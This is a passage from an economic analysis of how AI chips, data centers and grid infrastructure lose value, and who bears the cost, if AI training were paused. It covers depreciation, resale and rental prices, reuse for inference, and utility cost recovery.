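Nvidia replied to Burry that its customers write chips off over four to six years because they have seen chips stay busy that long. National Law Review reports this, citing CNBC's account of an Nvidia memo. Nvidia sells the chips and benefits if buyers expect them to last, and customers' use of that schedule doesn't show that it is right. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in November 2026 that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal responds to this kind of argument that a chip can still work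 without having earned enough to justify its price.

Brightman's estimate of about three years comes from a demanding test. According to Tully, Brightman counts a chip as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers the sum of running costs, yearly depreciation and the cost of capital. But an owner who has already paid for the chip should ignore depreciation, which is a sunk cost, and keep running the chip while revenue exceeds running costs.

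By Brightman's figures, the H100 made a profit of $36,000 in its second year, a return of 137 percent, and lost $4,400 in its fourth, a return of minus 34 percent. Those percentages imply an investment of about $26,000 in the second year and $13,000 in the fourth. That is a decline of roughly $6,600 a year, which is what a company would record if it spread the cost of a $40,000 machine evenly over six years. If the $4,400 loss includes that $6,600, the chip still took in about $2,000 more than it cost to run in its fourth year. Its economic life would then be at least four years, though perhaps not much more, since Tully reports that results got worse quickly after that.

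### What used chips sell for

Resale prices are a way to check how fast chips lose value without relying on company accounts. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked these prices while assembling DumpsterCluster, a working AI system made entirely of secondhand parts. It was built around 128 V100s, Nvidia data center chips three generations older than the current Blackwell line.

The V100 with 16 gigabytes of memory launched in May 2018 at $10,000. By March 2026 a used one cost $60 in bulk, down 99.4 percent. The A100 with 40 gigabytes launched two years after the V100 at $12,000, and its price had fallen 84.2 percent, to $1,900. In a separate performance comparison, the paper prices an A100, probably the 80-gigabyte version, at $5,800 and an H100 at $18,500.

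Cao and colleagues fitted a curve to the V100 and A100 prices:

Price = launch price × e^(−(age ÷ τ)^β)

Here τ sets how long the chip holds its value and β sets the shape of the decline. If β were 1, the chip would lose the same percentage of its value every year, while a β above 1 means that percentage rises with age. The estimates of β are 2.43 for the V100 and 4.66 for the A100. The fitted curve for the A100 implies that it kept about 73 percent of its price after four years and only 42 percent after five.

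The early part of these curves is mostly guesswork, because big data centers were still using the chips and few bulk lots came up for sale until three or four years after launch. The later part isn't exact either. The V100 curve implies a price of about $700 in May 2024, when the team paid $215 per chip. Wall Street Journal reporting cited by National Law Review points to the opposite pattern, with H100 systems selling for less than half the price of new ones by their third year.

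If some evidence puts the largest losses late and some puts them early, assuming an equal loss each year is a reasonable compromise. The H100 prices in Cao and colleagues' paper fit that assumption fairly well. The paper gives a 2024 list price of roughly $32,000, so a chip that sold for $18,500 in March 2026 had lost 42 percent of its value in about two years. If it kept losing the same dollar amount each year, it would be worthless when it was just under five years old.

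The DumpsterCluster also shows how long a chip can physically last. Its V100s ran a modern task for a year, answering requests with a 70-billion-parameter language model, although the team tested the chips first and kept 10 percent extra in case of failures. The V100s produced more text per second than H100s for each dollar spent on chips, but they used far more electricity per word, so the system makes financial sense only where power is cheap. An old chip's economic life usually ends this way, when a newer chip does the same work with so much less electricity that the old one is no longer worth running.

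### What old chips rent for

Rental prices are more encouraging for owners. The research firm SemiAnalysis surveys buyers and sellers of AI computing and publishes the results with its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. In the first half of 2023, an H100 on a one-year contract typically cost between $2.70 and $3.40 an hour. The range fell to between $1.45 and $1.95 by October 2025, roughly as people who believe chips have short lives would expect, but had risen to between $2.10 and $2.70 by April 2026.

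SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts the rise at almost 40 percent, from $1.70 in October to $2.35 in March. Demand had jumped as people made heavier use of AI agents, coding tools, and image and video generators. Much higher memory chip prices had also made new servers more expensive, which led some operators to delay or abandon installations. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the same rate they had signed two or three years earlier, some of them through 2028. An H100 from 2023 that is still under contract in 2028 will have outlasted Burry's estimate by at least two years.

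SemiAnalysis's broader index, which combines contract prices with cloud companies' short-term rental rates, stayed between $2.79 and $2.90 over the same months, from July 2025 to March 2026. The likely reason is that providers rarely change their posted prices and instead sell out, as they had by February.

Rents for the newest chips fell in late November 2026. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that the B300 fell to $10.85 an hour in the week to November 28, while the older H100 rose 2.1 percent to $2.95. The H200, which belongs to the same generation as the H100, rose 14.7 percent to $6.88. A gap that large between two similar chips suggests that the weekly figures are noisy, so the B300's fall over one week is weak evidence.

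### How resale prices can fall while rents rise

A chip's resale price can fall even as its rent rises, because rent is one period's income and the price reflects all the income a buyer expects from then on. Suppose a chip earns $10,000 a year after running costs and has three years left. Ignoring interest, a buyer would pay up to $30,000. A year later, a shortage has raised its annual income by a fifth, to $12,000, but only two years remain, so its price has fallen by a fifth, to $24,000.

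A used chip also can't earn anything without a server, a fast network, a powered building and a customer. An H100 rented around the clock at $2.35 an hour would bring in about $20,600 a year, more than the $18,500 that a used one cost in March 2026. If buyers could earn that rent with the chip alone, they would have bid the price up. Data center space was also getting more expensive, so much of the extra rent probably went to whoever already had chips installed and running.

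Rajgopal adds that the market for used AI chips is thin, so a price taken during a shortage or a glut can mislead. The steepest recorded falls in resale price are also for the V100 and A100, while the best evidence of rising rents is for the H100. Nobody has published both resale prices and rents for a single chip over the same months. In a pause, rents are the better guide to what an owner could earn by keeping the chips and putting them to other work. Resale prices matter more to an owner who has to sell or a lender with chips as collateral.

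### The cost of an idle year

An owner who takes an asset off its original job for a year still bears the capital charge, less whatever share of it other work recovers:

Cost of an idle year = (required return + yearly loss of value) × purchase cost × (1 − reuse share)

Suppose a new asset costs $100, its funders require an annual return of 8 percent, and it loses the same amount of value each year. For a reactor with a 40-year life, an idle first year costs $10.50, which is $2.50 in lost value plus the $8 return due to funders. For a chip with a four-year life, the lost value is $25, so the idle year costs $33. The last column of the table shows how much other work the chips would need for an idle year to cost no more than it does for a reactor, which has no other use.

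| Asset | Loss of value in the year | Required return | Cost if fully idle | Reuse share that matches the reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor, 40 years | $2.50 | $8.00 | $10.50 | none |
| Chip, six years | $16.67 | $8.00 | $24.67 | 57 percent |
| Chip, four years | $25.00 | $8.00 | $33.00 | 68 percent |
| Chip, three years | $33.33 | $8.00 | $41.33 | 75 percent |

The four-year chip breaks even with the reactor if other work recovers 68 percent of the chip's capital charge (1 − 10.50 ÷ 33 = 0.68). Above that share, taking the chip off its original job for a year costs less than doing the same with the reactor. If the chip does no other work, it costs about three times as much as the reactor. Burry's shortest estimate of chip life, two years, would raise the cost to $58 and the break-even share to 82 percent.

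The required return matters less than the asset's lifespan. The four-year chip needs a reuse share of about 61 percent with a 12 percent required return, and about 78 percent with a 4 percent return. A higher return narrows the relative gap between the two assets because it adds the same amount to the cost of an idle year for each.

The formula also works for shorter pauses. Leaving every four-year chip idle for six weeks, with no reuse, would cost a little under $4 per $100. The table assumes that every chip is new, but a company that has bought the same number of four-year chips each year owns many older ones, which have less value left to lose. A completely idle year would cost that company about $26 per $100 of original cost, which lowers the matching reuse share to 59 percent.

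The reactor's figure may be a bit high. Some of a reactor's aging comes from use, so a year switched off may only postpone part of its output. A chip gets little of that benefit because it loses most of its value to newer chips, which arrive whether or not the old one is running. A data center building is more like the reactor. CFO Dive reported that Microsoft would extend the accounting life of its data centers and offices from 15 years to 25 at the start of its 2027 fiscal year. On the same assumptions, leaving a 25-year building idle for a year costs $12 per $100.

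A company's accounts might show little of this cost. Alphabet starts depreciating equipment only when it is ready for use, so a chip waiting in an unfinished building loses value that does not yet appear as an expense. US accounting rules also require a write-down only if the cash a company expects from a group of assets, not discounted for delay, falls below their book value. A one-year pause could therefore be expensive without triggering a write-down.

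### When lost rent is the better measure

The capital charge is what an owner needs to earn to break even. Chips earn more than that in a shortage, so a pause then also costs the owner some profit. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* uses a rent of $2.40 an hour for an H100. At that rate, an owner who left a chip idle for a year would lose about $21,000 in rent and save only about $800 in electricity, assuming ten cents per kilowatt-hour and the paper's figure for power use, excluding cooling.

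By comparison, the annual capital charge on a $32,000 chip with a four-year life is about $10,600, or half the rent. But the rent also pays for the server, network and building around the chip. If these extras doubled the investment per chip and lost value at the same rate as the chip, the capital charge would be about $21,000, roughly equal to the rent.

For the newest equipment the gap can be much wider. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) estimates that a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building. Cloud companies quoted $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year to rent an equivalent rack. Running it cost about $0.2 million a year. At those prices the rack pays for itself in less than a year. Leaving it idle for that year would lose the owner $142 to $220 in rent, after running costs,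 for every $100 invested, which is several times the capital charge.

The three Bank of Italy economists argue that this quick payback means worries about short chip lives may be overstated. They also expect older chips to move to less demanding work. Their payback argument holds only while the chips are running, and a pause could idle them during the year in which they would have earned back their price.

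Their figure is close to an upper limit because it assumes that every chip is rented all the time at the quoted price. SemiAnalysis warns that buyers don't necessarily pay quoted prices. High rents also help an owner who can switch its chips to other work. A developer that stopped training and rented out its H100s at $2.40 an hour might recover more than the capital charge.

### If the halt is permanent

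A permanent halt changes the comparison, because the owner loses the asset's remaining value and no more. Shoreham was new when it closed, so its owner still had the plant's entire cost to recover. A fleet of chips would already have used up part of its value by the time of a halt.

Suppose every chip lasts four years and loses value evenly. If the company has always bought the same number each year, its chips are two years old on average, and about 50 percent of what they cost is left to lose. If purchases have been growing, more of the fleet is young. For purchases that grow continuously at rate g, and chips with a life of L years:

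Average age = 1 ÷ g − L ÷ (e^(gL) − 1)

Share of cost left to lose = 1 − average age ÷ L

If purchases double every year, g is 0.69, the average age of the chips is about 1.18 years, and about 71 percent of their cost is left to lose. Actual growth has been a little slower. Tully quotes a Bloomberg estimate that AI capital spending rose from $250 billion in 2024 to $650 billion in 2026, or about 61 percent a year. If spending on chips grew at the same rate throughout, about 65 percent of the fleet's cost would remain. The boom therefore makes a sudden halt more expensive, because companies own more chips and those chips are newer.

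Even so, a permanent halt destroys less value per dollar of chips than per dollar of new reactor, before counting salvage value. With an 8 percent return and no other use for either asset, a new reactor that stays shut has lost about $46 of every $100 after six years and $52 after seven, discounted to the start of the halt. The steady fleet of four-year chips loses its remaining $50 by the fourth year. Chips therefore lose more than the reactor in a halt of up to about six years, and less in a longer one. For a fleet whose purchases had been doubling, the reactor's loss would overtake the chips' loss between 11 and 12 years into the halt.

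### How a pause could slow obsolescence

All of these figures are based on a fixed chip life, but a pause could lengthen it. Chips lose value mainly because each new generation does more work for the same electricity, and electricity is scarce. Rajgopal recommends measuring this loss by replacement value, which is today's cost of buying the same amount of useful computing. If the next generation arrives late or improves less, the cost of replacing old chips falls more slowly, and so does their value.

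An industry-wide training pause might extend the useful life of existing chips by reducing orders for new ones and the money available to design them. If a chip lasted eight years instead of four, an idle year would cost $20.50 per $100 instead of $33, and other work would need to recover only about 49 percent of the capital charge to bring that cost down to the reactor's. A pause by a single developer would have almost no effect on chip life, because rivals would keep buying new chips.

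In early 2026, rents for old H100s rose when expensive memory slowed the arrival of new servers. SemiAnalysis concluded that higher rents lengthen the economic life of chips already in service. But demand was also growing, so we can't tell how much of the rise in rents came from the shortage of new servers. In a training pause, demand would probably fall, at least at first, so old chips might lack customers even without newer chips to compete with.

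The slowdown would also take time. Chip companies would still release the designs they had nearly finished, and customers who wanted inference would have reason to buy them because they use less power. A pause of a few months would probably end before the slowdown affected the value of old chips. A pause of several years might slow obsolescence considerably, but by then most of the chips in service when it began would be near the end of their lives.

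## Whether chips freed from training can be used or sold elsewhere

Most accelerators can do both training and inference, so an owner can usually switch one from training to inference by loading different software. The Long Island reactor never had a second use. But switching only saves the owner money if somebody pays for the new work. That work would have to recover about 68 percent of the capital charge on a chip with a four-year life before taking the chip off training cost no more than idling a reactor. Whether it can recover that much depends mostly on how many chips switch at once and who still wants them.

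### What training and inference need from a chip

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters. The chips run text through the model, measure the error in its predictions, then work backward to correct each parameter. By the usual approximation, this takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Inference only runs the text forward, which takes about two.

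Training also needs much more memory than running a finished model. Besides the parameters, the chips have to hold a correction for each one and a running record of earlier corrections, in total about 16 bytes per parameter in a common setup. A finished model can often run on one byte per parameter. A model with 500 billion parameters would then need 8 terabytes in training and half a terabyte in use. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 57 of them just to hold the model during training, while a single server with eight could run it and have room left for users' conversations. In practice, developers train such models on many thousands of chips because training on 57 would take far too long.

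The thousands of chips training a model must combine their results after each round of adjustments before starting the next, so one slow connection or failed chip can hold up all the others. Inference splits into separate requests, which different copies of the model can handle. The chips that share one copy must exchange data quickly, but separate copies don't need to communicate, so an operator can put them in different cities. Memory speed is usually the bottleneck when generating text, because a chip has to read the model's parameters again for each new token.

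A training cluster can take on inference more easily than a scattered collection of inference servers can take on training, though its owner loses some of what it paid for the network, which is faster than most inference needs. Clusters are easiest to switch when they have good outside connections and recent chips with plenty of memory. A site built only for training may lack the outside connections and backup power that a paid service requires. Google's TPUs and other in-house chips can also run both training and inference, but a tenant used to Nvidia's software may have to rewrite its code before renting them.

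Some chips used for training already spend much of their time on inference. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and the developer trains it on the results. Producing those attempts is inference, so switching these chips to serving paying customers would take little technical change.

### How much computing a pause would release

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with roughly $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to inference. Most of the research and development money went to experiments, trial runs and other development work rather than the final training runs of released models.

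Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites later estimates that research and development took about half of OpenAI's computing budget in 2025 and about 60 percent of Anthropic's. Using Anthropic's registration statement for its initial public offering, Gan also calculates that paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of the company's computing costs in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. Those costs were $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Downing (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, so at least $6.5 billion went to something other than serving paying customers.

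That $6.5 billion covers service to free users, Anthropic's own use of its models, and safety research, all of which might continue during a training pause. Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its research computing went to safety, but based this on rough labels covering one week.

How much computing a pause would free depends heavily on what counts as training. Suppose a developer uses 27 percent of its computing for paying customers, 10 percent for free users and internal work, and 63 percent for research and development. If final training runs are a fifth of the research, a ban on those alone frees about 13 percent of the total, and the developer can use that capacity for experiments. If the ban covers all research except the 6 percent of it devoted to safety, it frees about 59 percent of the total. Paying customers would need to use more than three times as much computing as before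 to absorb that.

Gan models two extremes, one in which all the freed computing can serve customers at once and one in which none of it can. The model covers what happens after capability research is finished, but the same question arises when research stops early. Anthropic's filing offers support for both. The company describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool" and reports that demand has historically exceeded its capacity. It also warns investors that if its needs change, it could be left with leased or dedicated equipment poorly suited to its new needs.

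### SpaceX and Colossus 1

Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest known training cluster to be put to a new use. SpaceX, whose AI division makes the Grok models, rented it to Anthropic in May 2026. According to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, it has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, a mix of H100s, H200s and newer GB200s.

SpaceX had struggled to use Colossus 1 for Grok before renting it to Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays Bloomberg's report that engineers ran into delays connecting it to two other campuses more than ten miles away. An aging network and the mixture of chips made matters worse. SpaceX told prospective shareholders only that the deal would "monetize unused compute capacity". Both accounts may be true, since a company has reason to leave chips unused if they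 don't suit its work.

Anthropic intended to use the chips mainly for inference, where many of the faults that SpaceX reportedly found matter much less. An older chip can slow down a newer one in a synchronized training run, but in inference each can serve its own users at its own speed. Anthropic's plan is good evidence that a cluster with serious drawbacks for frontier training can still be valuable for other work, at least while a rival is short of capacity.

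SpaceX's registration statement, *Form S-1* (2026), gives the original terms in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice. Because of that exit clause, Anthropic had firmly committed to much less than the total in Bloomberg's headline, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Spread over the chips at Colossus 1, the monthly payment comes to about $7.80 per chip-hour. That is an upper limit on the average rent, because the agreements also gave Anthropic chips at the newer Colossus 2.

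The exit dates later changed. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' filings and found that in June the earliest date for giving notice was around August 2026. By October there were two agreements, together worth about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity. Either side could give notice on the first from January 2027 and on the second from March. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. A 90-day clause therefore protects an owner that may want its chips back as well as a tenant that may stop needing them.

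Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, reports that Anthropic used $5.0 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, which Anthropic said cost "significantly more" than comparable computing under multi-year contracts. SpaceX earned about the same amount that quarter from an unnamed "Customer B", which supplied 34.5 percent of its revenue. Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*. Neither company's filing connects the two $5.0 billion figures.

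### The H200s that Anthropic may give back

In late November 2026, SemiAnalysis told clients that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX was already offering them to other tenants for early 2027 at around $5 an hour each. Parekh (2026), in the investment newsletter *AI*, puts the market rate at $6.53, which makes the discount about 23 percent. SpaceX had also cut its rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15–$15.50 an hour to $10–$12, roughly what its largest customers already paid.

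Press accounts such as 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* give the same figures because they all draw on the same client report, so they don't confirm one another. The filings establish that Anthropic can leave in 2027, but not that it will. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁* (2026), Anthropic executives had told stock analysts that the SpaceX agreement would not continue past mid-2027. Musk replied that Anthropic had told him it would very probably keep renting and wanted far more.

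Even at $5 an hour, the chips would be profitable. An H200 rented around the clock would bring in $43,800 a year, about twice the yearly capital charge of roughly $21,000 on an H100 and the equipment around it. An H200 may cost somewhat more than an H100, but the margin is wide enough to cover the difference. The discount would cost SpaceX about $670 million a year across the 50,000 chips.

However, $5 was an asking price, and a new tenant might bargain it down. The offer also came when demand was strong. It is a reasonable guide to a pause by a single developer, but a much weaker one if Anthropic's rivals were releasing chips too.

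The market had weakened further by early December. 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) reports SemiAnalysis's finding that contract rents for B300 and GB300 chips fell 10 percent in November, the first monthly fall on record for most of those contracts. SemiAnalysis attributed the fall to new supply and noted that contracts of up to five years had previously tied up most new chips. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* also describes a sudden surplus.

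Musk responded that there were now two markets. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) quotes him as saying that rents were falling for deployments of about 5,000 chips or fewer, while tightly connected clusters for training were getting more expensive. SpaceX was trying to rent GB300s from other companies for Grok's inference so it could use its remaining capacity at Colossus 2 for training. Musk has a commercial interest in this claim, but the pattern makes sense. If renters pay extra for tight connections mainly because they want to train, an industry-wide training pause would eliminate that premium, and the most expensive clusters would lose the most rent.

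### When the intended buyers disappear

A US export rule has already removed the main buyers of a working chip, Nvidia's H20. Nvidia designed it for China, to fit within American export limits. The chip has roughly 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed but slightly faster memory, so it is poor for training and fairly good for inference. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell H20s to China. Nvidia expected to write off up to $5.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. The actual charge was lower, at $4.5 billion, partly because Nvidia could reuse some of the materials.

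In the following quarter, Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China and reversed $180 million of the write-down. The chips therefore had some salvage value, but Nvidia sold only part of the stock because customers elsewhere could buy its better chips. The loss came from a change in who was allowed to buy the chips, as it would in a pause. Nvidia, the manufacturer, bore the loss because it had not yet sold them.

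The newer American restrictions that contributed to the November surplus have so far caused less trouble. They pushed Chinese companies out of data centers abroad, leaving about 300 megawatts of computing capacity that needs new tenants. At around two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that is enough for perhaps 150,000 of the newest accelerators. Customers everywhere can use these chips, so their owners mainly face a period of vacancy and some pressure on rents.

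Local governments and companies in China built hundreds of data centers in 2023 and 2024, and many expected to rent chips to developers training new models. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese press reports that up to 80 percent of the new computing capacity was unused. The monthly rent for a server with eight H100s had fallen from a peak of about 180,000 yuan to 75,000. In July, Reuters reported that many facilities were running at 20 to 30 percent of capacity and that officials were considering a national network to sell surplus computing power.

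This is the closest precedent for an industry-wide training pause, because many smaller Chinese developers gave up training large models at about the same time. They had little reason to continue after DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a strong model that anyone could use. Demand moved toward inference, but many of the new sites were in remote regions with cheap electricity and could not easily serve users in big cities.

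Distance alone is a weak explanation. A signal takes only about ten milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through fiber and back, while a chatbot often needs several seconds to answer. Poor connections, unsuitable chips and inexperienced operators probably mattered more, and some of the projects were speculative from the start. American hyperscalers have existing customers and much better networks, so their chips should be easier to reuse. Still, the Chinese case suggests that clusters aren't always interchangeable.

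### Why specialized assets sell cheaply when everyone is in trouble

*Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1992) explains why a useful asset may sell for a low price. The best buyer for an airliner, for example, is usually another airline. But a recession or a rise in fuel prices is likely to hurt all airlines at once, so when one has to sell its planes, the others may have no money to buy them. The seller must then turn to outsiders, who pay less because they can't use the planes as well and may have to hire people to run them.

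A simplified version of their argument gives:

Sale price = the larger of what outsiders would pay and what industry buyers can afford, up to the asset's value in its best use

Suppose a cluster is worth $1 billion to another AI developer and $400 million to an outsider. If rival developers have plenty of cash and compete for it, it sells for close to $1 billion. If they can raise only $700 million, that becomes the price. If they can raise less than $400 million, the outsider gets it for $400 million, although it is worth far more to a developer.

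Todd Pulvino tested the idea in 1998 with records of used aircraft sales. Airlines short of money received lower prices than their richer competitors and were more likely to sell to buyers outside the industry, especially in a downturn. Aircraft are a fairly good comparison for chips, since both keep working when they change owners.

Airlines in a recession still want more planes but can't afford them, so wealthy buyers can stop plane prices from falling below the planes' value in use. But an industry-wide training pause would reduce the chips' value in use itself. Amazon or Google might have plenty of cash, but they wouldn't be allowed to train on the chips, so they would pay at most what the chips could earn from inference.

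Wealth matters more for sellers. A company that can wait does not have to accept the first offer, but one that borrowed against its chips may have to sell within weeks, when its natural buyers may also be short of credit. Shleifer and Vishny described this weakness. Musk wrote in October 2026 that lenders had almost entirely cut off credit to companies without large revenue from businesses other than AI data centers. If so, the neoclouds would already have this weakness when a pause began.

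There are also few buyers outside AI. Data center chips have no display connections for video games, and scientific simulations often need high-precision arithmetic that some newer chips do poorly. Nvidia cut the B300's speed at such arithmetic by more than 90 percent compared with the B200, to make room for AI calculations. The newest chips are therefore harder to sell outside AI than older ones.

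### How far rents could fall

The three kinds of pause have very different effects on supply and demand. In a hypothetical market, 100 identical chips, 50 for training and 50 for inference, all rent for $2.40 an hour. The hourly capital charge, including the chip's share of its server, network and building, is also $2.40. Running a chip costs ten cents an hour.

The effect of extra supply depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If the elasticity is constant:

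New rent = old rent × (old number of chips ÷ new number of chips)^(1 ÷ elasticity)

Gan cites research that puts the short-run elasticity of demand for language-model tokens just above one, and adds that the long-run response may be larger. The table uses 1.1 for the short run and 2 as a more hopeful figure, and assumes that token prices move in proportion to chip rents. In the single-developer pause, one company stops using ten of the training chips and rents them to everyone else.

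| Type of pause | Chips available to remaining users | Rent and reuse share, elasticity 1.1 | Rent and reuse share, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-developer training pause | Rise from 90 to 100 | $2.18, 87 percent | $2.28, 91 percent |
| Industry-wide training pause | Rise from 50 to 100 | $1.28, 49 percent | $1.70, 67 percent |
| Compute shutdown | No permitted users | None, 0 percent | None, 0 percent |

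The 68 percent needed to match the reactor corresponds to a rent of about $1.73 here. The rent would be well above that if only one developer paused. In an industry-wide pause, it would be well below $1.73 at the lower elasticity and just below it at the higher one. The gap would be larger if more of the chips had been used for training. If customers had started with only 27 of the 100 chips, the most that paying customers could have used at Anthropic in the first half of 2026, and the other 73 had all switched, the reuse share would be 26 percent at the lower elasticity and 48 percent at the higher one.

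Owners would also earn less on chips that were already doing inference. With an elasticity of 1.1, the original 50 inference chips bring in $120 an hour before the pause, and all 100 bring in about $128 afterward. Adding 50 chips therefore raises the owners' combined revenue by about $8 an hour, or $3 after running costs.

Most of the benefit would go to customers. In this example, users value the additional service at about $86 an hour, compared with $8 in extra revenue. The switched chips recover about 67 percent of their capital charge if customers' gain is included, but 49 percent if only the rent on those chips is counted. As with the fiber bust, part of the investors' loss would go to customers as cheap service. Company accounts would therefore overstate the pause's cost to the economy as a whole.

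Two things could keep rents higher than the table suggests. Gan argues that Anthropic already sells less inference than customers would buy, to keep chips for research. The first chips freed from training might therefore be used for inference without any price cut. Demand has also been growing quickly. Anthropic's revenue rose 47 percent in the third quarter of 2026. If demand for inference grew at that rate, it would double in five to six months and absorb the surplus in the example.

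But much of that growth came from better models, which a training pause would delay. Manufacturers would also keep shipping new chips, at least for a while. Parekh quotes a JPMorgan estimate that they will ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026. An industry-wide pause that began in early 2027 would add the freed training chips to a market already receiving many new ones.

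### Rules that could block reuse or resale

These calculations assume that owners may use their chips for anything except training. Officials enforcing a pause might not allow that, because a secondhand market could help somebody train in secret. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors a halt to the most advanced AI development, drafted an international agreement that would move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. Inference could continue there, but a company could not sell a large batch of chips to a buyer who planned to run them outside those facilities. Even the 128 old V100s in the DumpsterCluster would be close to the limit, measured by peak speed.

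Inspectors would also have to tell permitted work from forbidden work. Cloud providers can often distinguish training from inference by how the chips behave, but Gan notes that safety research is hard to separate from capability research. Reinforcement learning adds to the difficulty because a developer could use ordinary inference during a pause to generate millions of solved problems, then train on them afterward. Anthropic plans its computing as a whole rather than by individual workload, so it would need new records to show inspectors what each chip was doing.

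If regulators kept the freed chips switched off until such records existed, three idle months would cost about $8 for every $100 of new chips with a four-year life. A strict rule might keep them off for the entire training pause. The pause would then cost the owners of those chips as much as a compute shutdown, even while other chips kept serving customers. Rules on resale would matter less to a hyperscaler with its own inference business than to a small company that could repay its lenders only by selling its chips.

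## Buildings, power supply and the electricity customers who may pay for them

No utility commission lets the owner of an idle AI chip recover its cost from the public's electricity bills. But utilities are building power plants and lines to supply AI chips under the same kind of regulation that left Long Island customers paying for the Shoreham nuclear plant, so electricity customers may have to pay for this infrastructure even if it goes unused.

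### What a data center costs, and who owns each part

Van Nieuwerburgh's representative 200-megawatt campus costs $8.2 billion, including about $5.5 billion for computing equipment. A utility may also have to build power plants and lines outside the campus. Entergy, a utility in the American South, wants to build seven gas-fired plants in Louisiana for a Meta data center, at about $2.4 million per megawatt according to figures in Arbaje (2026), *Meta Hides Data Center Info As it Pushes More Risks to Entergy's Customers*. At that price, a plant sized for the campus would cost about $0.5 billion. Lines and substations might add $0.1 billion.

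| Part | Cost | Share | Life in years | Usual owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networks | $5.5 billion | 62 percent | 3 to 6 | Data center owner or tenant |
| Land and building | $0.8 billion | 9 percent | 25 | Data center owner |
| Cooling | $0.6 billion | 7 percent | 20 | Data center owner |
| Electrical equipment on site | $1.3 billion | 15 percent | 20 | Data center owner |
| Grid connection | $0.1 billion | 1 percent | 30 to 50 | Utility |
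| New generation | $0.5 billion | 6 percent | 30 | Utility |

The split between building, cooling and electrical equipment is illustrative, as are the 20-year lives. The building's 25-year life is Microsoft's new accounting figure. The range for grid equipment comes from *Beyond the Headlines* (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), a study by the energy consultancy E3. Earthjustice, an environmental law group fighting the Louisiana plants, gives a gas plant a 30-year life.

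On these figures, a utility owns about 7 percent of the total and could try to recover that part from all its customers. The share varies between real projects. S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025) put Entergy's investment at about $5 billion for the first 2,200 megawatts of Meta's Louisiana data center. Building and equipping that much capacity would cost about $90 billion at Van Nieuwerburgh's cost per megawatt, so the utility's share would be roughly 5 percent. The proposed expansion needs more than $15 billion of utility projects for about 2,800 additional megawatts of computing, so the utility's share of the expansion would be nearly 12 percent.

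The utility's share also grows as the chips age. If the chips lost all their value in four years and nobody replaced them, the power plant and lines would make up about a fifth of the value that remained.

Some developers generate their own electricity instead of buying it from a utility. Latitude Media's *What happens when the biggest customer on the grid can walk away?* cites a February 2026 estimate of 56 gigawatts of such capacity under development at data centers, about three-quarters of it fueled by natural gas. If a pause idled those plants, their owners would bear the loss, as they would for the chips.

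### How a utility's loss reaches its customers

The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) covers what other states do when a utility builds for a large customer that never arrives or leaves early. According to the survey, regulators typically let the utility record the unrecovered cost as a regulatory asset, as LILCO did, and may let it collect that cost through future rates. They may first review whether the spending was prudent, meaning reasonable given what the utility knew at the time. Some states let utilities recover the money by issuing bonds that customers repay, which lowers the interest cost but leaves customers with the debt.

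A prudence review would probably give customers little protection in an AI pause. A utility that built a plant in 2026 for a creditworthy customer with a signed contract could argue that nobody expected a halt in 2029.

Customers can also end up paying more without any regulator approving a special charge. The cost of a grid barely falls when a big customer leaves, so the remaining customers have to share nearly the same fixed costs. Data centers are unusually valuable customers because they buy far more electricity than homes do for each megawatt of capacity that the utility has to maintain. Their average demand is 80 to 90 percent of their peak, according to Bertolacini and colleagues, compared with 30 to 40 percent for homes.

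### Large-load tariffs, term by term

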